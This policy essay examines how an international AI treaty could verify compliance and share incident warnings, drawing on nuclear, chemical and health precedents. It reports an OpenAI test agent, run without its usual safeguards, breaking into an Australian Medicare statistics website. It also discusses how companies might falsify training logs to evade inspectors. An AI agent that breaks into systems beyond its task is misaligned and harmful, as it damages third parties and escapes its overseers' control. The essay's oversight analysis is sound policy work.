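The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex is more detailed than anything in the MIRI drafts. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and its employees may see only what their work requires. They sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential information about it. Other members routinely receive a country's declarations but must protect them.

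If an OPCW employee leaks a secret, the director-general can lift that person's immunity so that a national court can prosecute. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A chemical company can probably accept this risk, but an AI company could lose a model worth billions. An AI treaty might need a compensation fund, funded by its richest members.

The convention also protects secrets during challenge inspections through "managed access". The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may let inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns another way.

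Some of these measures would work well in a data centre. Inspectors could pick 20 server racks at random from 200, or ask only whether a training run had passed a limit. But managed access also lets the host log off its computers and turn off data displays, which in a data centre would hide the evidence inspectors had come to see. An AI treaty would need its own list of what a host may hide. It could, for example, let the host hide customers' names and the contents of their files, but not the number of chips in use or the connections between them.

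The IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Scher and colleagues note that its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. Countries may also reject individual inspectors. Still, Iran has accused inspectors of passing on its secrets.

A less well-known IAEA rule may be more useful for AI. If a country considers the design of a nuclear plant especially sensitive, it can ask the agency to study the plans on the country's own premises. The plans stay there, but the country must keep them available in case inspectors want to look again. Training code and model weights could be handled the same way, so that the international body would have no copies at its headquarters for anyone to steal.

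### Proving one fact without showing the rest

Secrecy rules depend on people keeping their promises. Technical methods can reduce this dependence by giving inspectors the answer to one question and little other information.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used such a method. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that Soviet inspectors could enter its own most secret factories. The two sides settled for narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

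Scher and colleagues propose a similar check on a data centre's cables. Training a large model depends on fast connections between chips, so inspectors who confirmed that the cables linking them were all slow could be fairly sure that nobody was training one there. The inspectors would not need to read any code. Better training methods could weaken this check.

For legal training runs, inspectors could use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single character in the file produces a completely different one. As long as the method is sound, nobody can reconstruct the file from its code.

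Suppose a company finishes a training run on 3 March and sends the international body a hash of its training log, a 64-character code that reveals nothing about how the company trains its models. The company keeps the log. In June another government claims that the run secretly used 8-bit arithmetic. An inspector visits the company, hashes the log again and compares the result with the code from March. If someone has since changed "8-bit" to "16-bit" in the log, the two codes will not match. If they match, the inspector can read the log knowing that nobody has altered it since March.

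If the record is short, the company should add a long random number to it before calculating the hash, and show that number to the inspector later. Otherwise, the body could work out the contents of a record containing only a FLOP total by calculating the hashes of millions of likely totals until one matched.

A hash can't show that the original log was true. To test that, the company could divide the run into 1,000 segments, save the model after each one, and submit a separate hash for every segment. Inspectors would then choose 60 segments at random and repeat the calculations. If the company had falsified 50 segments, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one, while seeing only 6% of the record. For a run that took 7.3 days on 2,000 H100s, repeating the 60 segments would take about ten and a half hours on the same chips.

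When inspectors repeat a company's work, the results might not match exactly, because AI chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. Inspectors would have to allow small differences without giving a cheater room to hide larger ones. The draft treaty suggests repeating the work at an ISIA facility, so code and data would have to leave the company. Repeating it on site, on a computer that both sides had checked, would be safer.

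The log would also have to cover all the time the chips were available. If it accounted for only 60 of the 90 days between two register updates, 2,000 H100s could have performed 2 × 10^24 operations in the missing 30 days, twice the legal limit. These measures would not help with undeclared clusters.

Any device that inspectors install could be a spying tool, as the relay stations in Iraq were. One precaution is to publish the design and have the manufacturer deliver several identical devices. The host country would choose some at random to take apart, and the inspectors would install one of the others.

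Of these methods, hashing is ready now, because ordinary software has relied on it for decades. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that its training followed a rule without revealing the code or data, still take far too much computation for large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance while protecting secrets, including security features in chips and separate monitoring devices. It says that many of the technologies still need to be built and tested.

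Secure chips that report on their own use may still be years away, but Scher and colleagues think less secure, workable versions might be ready within months. They also think adding secure mechanisms to existing chips could take one or two years once governments had located the chips. In the meantime, both drafts would give a government that can't accept continuous inspection of a military data centre one other choice, which is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

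## Direct warnings between governments about AI incidents

If an AI agent running in one country were breaking into a hospital's computers in another, the hospital's government would need a warning from the first country's government within hours. Inspectors who read training logs can find out whether a country broke a treaty last month, but that wouldn't help the hospital during the attack.

An incident notification warns another government about a single event, so that it can protect its own systems and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Declarations serve a different purpose, because other countries use them to check compliance. Governments can exchange warnings without a treaty, since neither side has to accept limits or admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear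 arsenals.

A government could still be reluctant to give a warning that reveals its own violation of the treaty. If an agent escaped during a forbidden training run, for example, warning neighbouring countries would mean admitting to the run. Conjecture's draft treaty puts the leaders' hotline and the duty to report suspected cheating in the same article, which would do nothing to ease that worry.

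### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent by having it research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on its public models. It tried to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute and failed. Then, between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in California), it broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

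The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI, whose email sat unread |
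| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | OpenAI and Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Also Australia's signals intelligence agency and, from 17 September, the responsible minister's office |

OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after someone in the minister's office asked by text message whether anybody had told it.

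OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September but did not bring up the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian's reporting. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI said it had been validating and investigating the facts, and later conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

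A channel between the US and Australian governments would not have changed much by itself. No American official appears in the timeline before Australia's leaders heard the news, and the US government may not have known either. The US could have passed on a warning only if OpenAI had been required to give it one.

If OpenAI had been required to tell Washington within 72 hours of discovering the incident, the limit New York will set for some incidents from 2027, and Washington had been required to tell a staffed desk in Canberra within another 24 hours, Australia would have known by 16 August. That is 25 days before the email arrived and 34 days before the prime minister's office heard. Australia could have taken the site offline about a month earlier, reducing the time in which anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. These deadlines would not have changed the first 54 days, because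 nobody had yet noticed the incident.

Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites seem to have been normal visits. But even if the breach had been more serious, OpenAI would still have needed weeks to review its logs, and Services Australia would still have taken a day and a half to open its mail.

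### What a working channel needs

Governments that wanted to do better would have to agree on six things:

- a trigger, meaning a rule for which incidents call for a warning
- a named contact on each side, on duty day and night
- a standard format for the message
- a deadline
- a way to prove that the message is genuine
- a rule on what the recipient may do with the information afterwards

Sending warnings in two stages could get them out sooner. OpenAI's email was fairly informative about what the agent had done, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the company had spent four weeks investigating before it sent anything. The first message could be five lines long: what kind of system was involved, when it acted, which foreign computers it reached, whether it is still active, and whom to call. A second message could explain the cause weeks later.

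Warnings are harder to authenticate now than when the first hotline opened in 1963, because an AI model can imitate an official's voice and writing. A forged warning could persuade a government to shut down a working network or blame the wrong country. On that hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union each made the code tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. Digital signatures can now authenticate warnings, as long as officials exchange the keys in person beforehand.

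A government could also lie in a genuine message. If its hackers were caught, for example, it might blame an escaped AI agent. The recipient could ask that government to stop the activity within an hour and to send a hash of the agent's logs immediately. The hash would make it harder to rewrite the logs before experts from both sides compared their findings.

Governments are most likely to fight over the last item on the list. The recipient's own hackers can learn how to break in from a description of how an agent did it. The description may also lead to lawsuits, sanctions or bad press. Even in the Australian case, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A reasonable rule would let the recipient use a warning to protect its systems and to alert whoever runs them, but not to punish the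 sender. The recipient could still act on evidence it had collected itself.

### Hotlines with Moscow and Beijing

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegraph. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador recalling how he handed them to a messenger and prayed that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. A direct link had been suggested in 1958 but not set up, according to the Stanley Center (2020). The United States proposed one again two months after the crisis, and it was working by August 1963.

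The hotline carried text, which gave translators and leaders time to think. Operators sent a test message every hour, so they would soon notice a fault. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* counts dozens of uses during the Cold War. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were heading for the area only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers watching the planes on radar could have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

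In 1971 the two governments added a promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Ruhl recommends both agreements as models for AI, partly because governments could copy them without first settling arguments over chip exports.

Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Their staff exchanged written notices around the clock, mostly about routine events such as missile tests, and left crises to the hotline. A channel that is used only in emergencies will probably fail when it is needed. Routine traffic helps prepare staff on both sides for an emergency, because they already know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like.

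Hotlines to Beijing have a worse record. The United States and China set one up between their leaders in 1998 and another between their militaries in 2008. China has left American calls unanswered in several crises, according to Friedensnews' *US-China-ABC-Waffen-Krisenhotline defekt* (2024), a German version of another article by Ruhl. American calls also went unanswered in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

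On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

In the balloon episode, a minister refused to talk to a government he was angry with. A duty officer could receive a written AI warning, acknowledge it and pass it up even while the minister kept refusing calls. The episode is therefore a strong argument for written messages and permanent staff, but weak evidence about whether China would warn others of an accident of its own. Its conduct during disease outbreaks is better evidence.

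### Chernobyl and the early COVID-19 reports

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing to its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive particles on their shoes and traced them to a source outside the plant. That evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, the Soviet government admitted that there had been an accident.

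Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl accident. It requires a country to warn the states that an accident may affect "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, if radioactive material may cross a border and matter for safety there. Each country names a contact point, and the convention lists what the warning should contain, including the accident's time, place and presumed cause. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. An AI agreement would probably also exclude military systems, and so would not cover some of the incidents that most need a warning.

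Radiation also exposes a government that hides a nuclear accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to Russia, which denied being the source. An AI agent that breaks into computers releases nothing that distant monitoring stations could detect, and the computers' owner may never look for signs of a break-in.

The World Health Organization's rules for disease outbreaks, in force since 2007, are more precise. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a notice.

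This is the best available model for an AI trigger because it can require a warning before anyone has died. Under an AI version, a government could ask whether the harm was serious, whether the system did something its developer had not intended, whether it reached computers in another country, and whether that country might take it for an attack. Two yes answers would trigger a warning. The Medicare breach would have qualified on the second and third questions even though it did little harm. The false visa applications would have stayed a domestic matter, since agents from Anthropic, an American company, had sent them to an American website.

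The rules did not work as intended in Wuhan. Doctors there reported unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials by 27 December 2019. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December, from a notice on the city health authority's website and from a service that scans the news for outbreaks. It asked China for details the next day. Countries are supposed to answer such a request within 24 hours, but China replied on 3 January. It confirmed only on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Meanwhile, police had reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about it.

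Bad news was held up on its way to the capital, which could as easily happen between an AI laboratory and a ministry. But the WHO could ask China for information without waiting for it to come forward, and an AI channel should give the recipient the same right. With that right, if Australian staff had noticed strange traffic from OpenAI's computers in June, they could have asked Washington about it and expected an answer the next day.

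Countries that report incidents quickly and honestly can also suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that sees its AI companies banned abroad after its first warning may hesitate to send a second.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, then none for two years. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again.

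On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) notes that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that followed, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. China's State Council used the same words with "AI" in place of "SI". Both promised another round of talks in or by November, and neither described how the channel would work.

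Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had said which incidents would count. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on the threshold, the staff, or what either side should do after an alert. The table compares the channel with the nuclear and health systems.

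| | Nuclear accident convention | WHO rules | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Radioactive release that may cross a border | Two yes answers out of four, or a listed disease | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Contact | A named authority in each country | A national office on call at all hours | None announced |
| Contents | Time, place, cause, likely spread | Case numbers, test results, control measures | None announced |
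| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Prompt, with no number of hours |
| Authentication | Secure IAEA website for registered contacts | Messages go through the national office | None announced |
| Later use | Free, unless the sender asks for confidence | The WHO tells other countries in confidence and publishes in set cases | None announced |

The governments may have settled more of this in private. If so, they have no obvious reason to hide the deadline or the name of the office, and companies would need to know both.

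It isn't clear which office would handle these warnings. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs economic policy, has led them for China. Neither the Treasury nor He's office is an obvious place for an overnight desk that deals with runaway software. In 2024 the White House and the State Department led for the United States and the foreign ministry led for China, with support from four Chinese technology and planning agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. As with treaty declarations, the State Department would be a better choice. Its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has handled this kind of message since 1988, and its career staff would stay on when the president changed.

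### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was supposed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the two sides would also exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* said they were expected to work out the details of the channel that day.

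They announced none. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In Xinhua's vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

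*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". On the day of the meeting, he had also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A warning channel does not regulate anyone, so he could hold both positions.

As of early December there was no public sign that the channel was operating. The two presidents were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

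### A useful start, or as far as rivalry allows

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the mechanism could work without strategic trust because it rests on the two countries' shared vulnerabilities. He told The Straits Times that it would need contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures, about half of the items listed above. His colleague Xiao Qian made a similar case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), three weeks before the September summit. Another Chinese expert, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, such as joint exercises based on imagined incidents.

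American supporters have modest hopes too. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest gain would be a conversation about how each side sees the risks. Paul Triolo would have each government warn the other when an AI agent gets into websites in the other's country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would call for a warning under Triolo's approach, but not if warnings were limited to the harms Chan describes.

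Others doubt that the channel will achieve much. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the two governments would use it well, and notes that it doesn't include companies. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche objects that without shared criteria a technical fault could still look like an attack.

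McGuire is probably right about the relationship as a whole, but a warning channel requires less of the two governments than almost anything else they might agree on. The sender often benefits too, because a warning can help it avoid retaliation for an accident. A more awkward problem is that the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American companies, so the United States might send most of the early warnings and get few back. Critics in Congress would ask what it was gaining. Chinese companies may also disclose less, and the United States could not tell this from the channel.

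If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, so even a warning within an hour could be too late. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI systems autonomously attacking nuclear command networks. In such a case, the ban would help more than the hotline because it would apply before anyone had time to send a message.

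### Singapore's proposal for a reporting pilot

A larger group of countries has taken a different approach by calling for control and international oversight of frontier AI models. The leaders of the EU and 20 other countries made the call on 21 September, in a declaration led by Norway and Finland. Eleven more countries have endorsed it since, including France and Switzerland, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders hosted an online meeting with 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October.

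Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot for reporting AI incidents at the meeting. Countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he wanted participation to remain voluntary. Wong also wanted to include near misses that governments and businesses notice as users of AI models, since most knowledge about the models' safety comes from their developers.

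He uses aviation as his model. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it with as little delay as possible, and investigators look for causes without assigning blame. The United States also lets pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who does so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was not deliberate. This is a practical way to address the problem of later use, and a trial program for AI incidents could copy it.

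A scheme like this would mostly help governments learn from each other's incidents, and it would be too slow to stop an attack in progress. After the Medicare breach, for example, Australia could have told the other governments how the agent got in, and they could have checked their own statistics portals for the same flaw. The institutes' network is one body that could run the scheme, although its founding mission did not include incidents.

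Wong would rather not begin with "an elaborate new international architecture". Aviation had one early on, though, since its reporting rules rest on a convention that governments signed in 1944 and that nearly every country has now joined. A voluntary pilot can test categories and forms without such a convention. Getting a government to report an incident that embarrasses it is harder, and the countries with the most to report would have to join. The companies behind the incidents that prompted the proposal (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) are all American.

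## What happens when a country stops sharing

A government can leave a voluntary reporting scheme by not sending reports. Binding treaties make this harder, but governments have stopped sharing under them too, usually in stages. Their reports arrive late or incomplete, then they keep inspectors out, and eventually they may leave the treaty. The table shows what each step would mean under an AI treaty.

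| What the country does | What its partners lose at once | What they can replace themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a late or incomplete chip register | A current list to compare with other evidence | Satellite pictures of large data centres, and sales records from foreign suppliers |
| Shuts inspectors out | Knowledge of what the chips are computing | Signs that a large site is running, such as heat and power use |
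| Leaves the treaty | The right to ask questions and demand access | Only what their own intelligence services can find |

If a country files its register late, the harm is limited as long as inspectors are still at the declared sites. Losing access to those sites is much worse, because a banned training run might take only days or weeks.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Every March and September they exchanged databases of their forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between exchanges they notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START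 at a Glance*.

Inspections tested whether the databases were right. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at working bases. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Covers could hide the warheads' design but not their number. The two sides carried out 328 inspections in all and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

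The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

The United States responded with four steps that it called proportionate and reversible (US State Department, *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty*, 2023). It withheld its database, notifications and missile test data, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. But it still published its overall totals in May 2023 and kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989.

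Two years later, the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) said that American officials were highly confident Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but could not rule out that it had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment came from national technical means, which shows how capable those can be. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, likewise thought that satellites could probably check the limits on missiles and launchers, but that the warhead limit would be harder to check without notifications and inspections.

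Small violations matter more under an AI treaty than under a nuclear arms treaty. A few extra warheads make little difference when each side has about 1,500, but one undetected training run could produce the model that the AI treaty was meant to prevent.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. The United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

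Little else replaced the treaty. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Their statement does not provide for a database or inspections.

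New START's expiry also ended the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite now detects interference, analysts could suspect an attack is under way. The 1988 agreement on launch notices does not depend on New START, and the two sides were still using it in November 2025. The parties to an AI treaty should likewise put incident warnings in a separate agreement, so that the warnings can continue if the treaty's limits collapse.

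Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose a substitute for inspections that rivals might accept, in which each side would help the other's satellites, for example by opening missile silo doors as a satellite passed over. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union observed the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986 without on-site inspections. A country that refused to admit inspectors to a data centre could similarly switch it off for a day while satellites checked that it cooled down. This would work only for large sites and would not show what the chips did on other days.

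### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice and take photographs. The cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Officers from the country being photographed flew on the aircraft, which made it hard for that country to call the pictures fake. Any member could buy copies of the pictures from any flight, so a country with no satellites or suitable aircraft could still examine Russian bases.

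The treaty's 34 members together made more than 1,500 flights. The United States accused Russia of breaking the rules, mainly by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left six months later. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share pictures of its territory with the United States. Russia said it did not get this guarantee, and it left in December 2021, about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

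The United States lost little imagery, because its satellites take better pictures than the treaty's cameras. Members such as Estonia and Latvia, which have no spy satellites, lost more. They could still fly over the remaining members, but not over Russia, the country they most wanted to watch. For images of Russia, they could buy commercial satellite pictures, which by then were about as sharp as the treaty's, or ask the United States to share its own.

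Both substitutes depend on somebody else's permission. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures it had been providing through a government programme. If the CTB bought pictures of suspected data centres for its smaller members, it would need suppliers in several countries.

The American complaints about Russia were serious, but leaving was a poor way to enforce the treaty. Russia's restrictions affected a small part of its territory, while the two withdrawals closed all of it. The United States and China could likewise cut off other countries' information by leaving an AI treaty. They have the best intelligence services, so they would miss the shared information least.

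### Iran

In a 2015 agreement with six world powers and the EU, Iran accepted much closer monitoring than most countries do. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In February 2021, under a law its parliament had passed, Iran stopped allowing short-notice visits to undeclared places and cut off the IAEA's access to recordings from many of its cameras. In June 2022, within days of the agency's board voting to criticize it, Iran removed 27 cameras.

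Inspectors still visited Iran's enrichment plants and measured its uranium almost daily until June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). A new American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors again lost most of their access.

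| Period | What inspectors could check | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Uranium stocks and enrichment plants | Recordings of centrifuge production |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Uranium stocks and enrichment plants | Many of the cameras themselves |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Many undamaged sites, after a break | The uranium stocks and the bombed sites |
| Since February 2026 | The Bushehr power plant, on a few visits | Nearly everything else |

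The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the first attacks began. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the location of that uranium or of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

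Satellites gave the agency some of the information its inspectors could no longer collect. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. But Iran kept its most enriched uranium in containers about the size of a diver's air tank, which satellites can't follow inside a lorry or a tunnel.

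On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. The attack prevented the visit, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the facility is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Iran argues that inspections help its enemies. Shortly before the 2025 attack, Iranian media published what they said were captured Israeli documents and claimed these showed that the agency had passed confidential information to Israel. There is no public confirmation of this. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi replied that the agency would try to protect confidential information. A government that offers rewards for tips about hidden AI work should expect inspectors to face the same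 suspicion.

Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said that month that the agency probably wanted to see the bombed sites to measure how well American weapons had worked. This worry is reasonable even if every inspector is honest, because an accurate report on the damage would help the attackers decide whether to strike again.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says it is meeting its obligations but need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Gharibabadi ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war definitively ends.

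Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent for their draft treaty's Protective Actions, which could include bombing a data centre. The strikes heavily damaged the plants, but they also ended near-daily inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of the nuclear material that most needed monitoring.

### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors avoid weighing every container on every visit by measuring the contents once, closing the container with a seal that shows tampering, and pointing a camera at it. If the seal is intact on the next visit and the recording shows no movement, the old measurement still holds. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge."

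After a gap, the inspectors have to measure everything again and compare the results with the owner's records of what it made, used and moved. If the owner made something during the gap and left it out of the records, the inspectors may never find out.

In 2021 Iran agreed to keep some of the agency's cameras running but held on to the recordings, which it was to release if the United States lifted sanctions. That September Grossi told the board that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly, in remarks quoted by the International Crisis Group. Iran never handed over the recordings, and the agency later concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made. This mattered much more after June 2025, because anyone trying to enrich the missing uranium at a secret site would need centrifuges.

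The same problem would be worse with AI. Suppose a country shuts inspectors out of a data centre with 2,000 H100s for 60 days. When they return, they can compare the serial numbers with the register and confirm within a day or two that all 2,000 chips are still there. But the chips could have finished four banned training runs during those 60 days.

Inspectors can't recount AI models the way they can recount uranium. If they ever find all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's uranium, they will know that none of it is anywhere else. But if they find a copy of a model on a disk and watch the owner delete it, they still won't know whether other copies exist. The owner could have sent one abroad the day after training ended.

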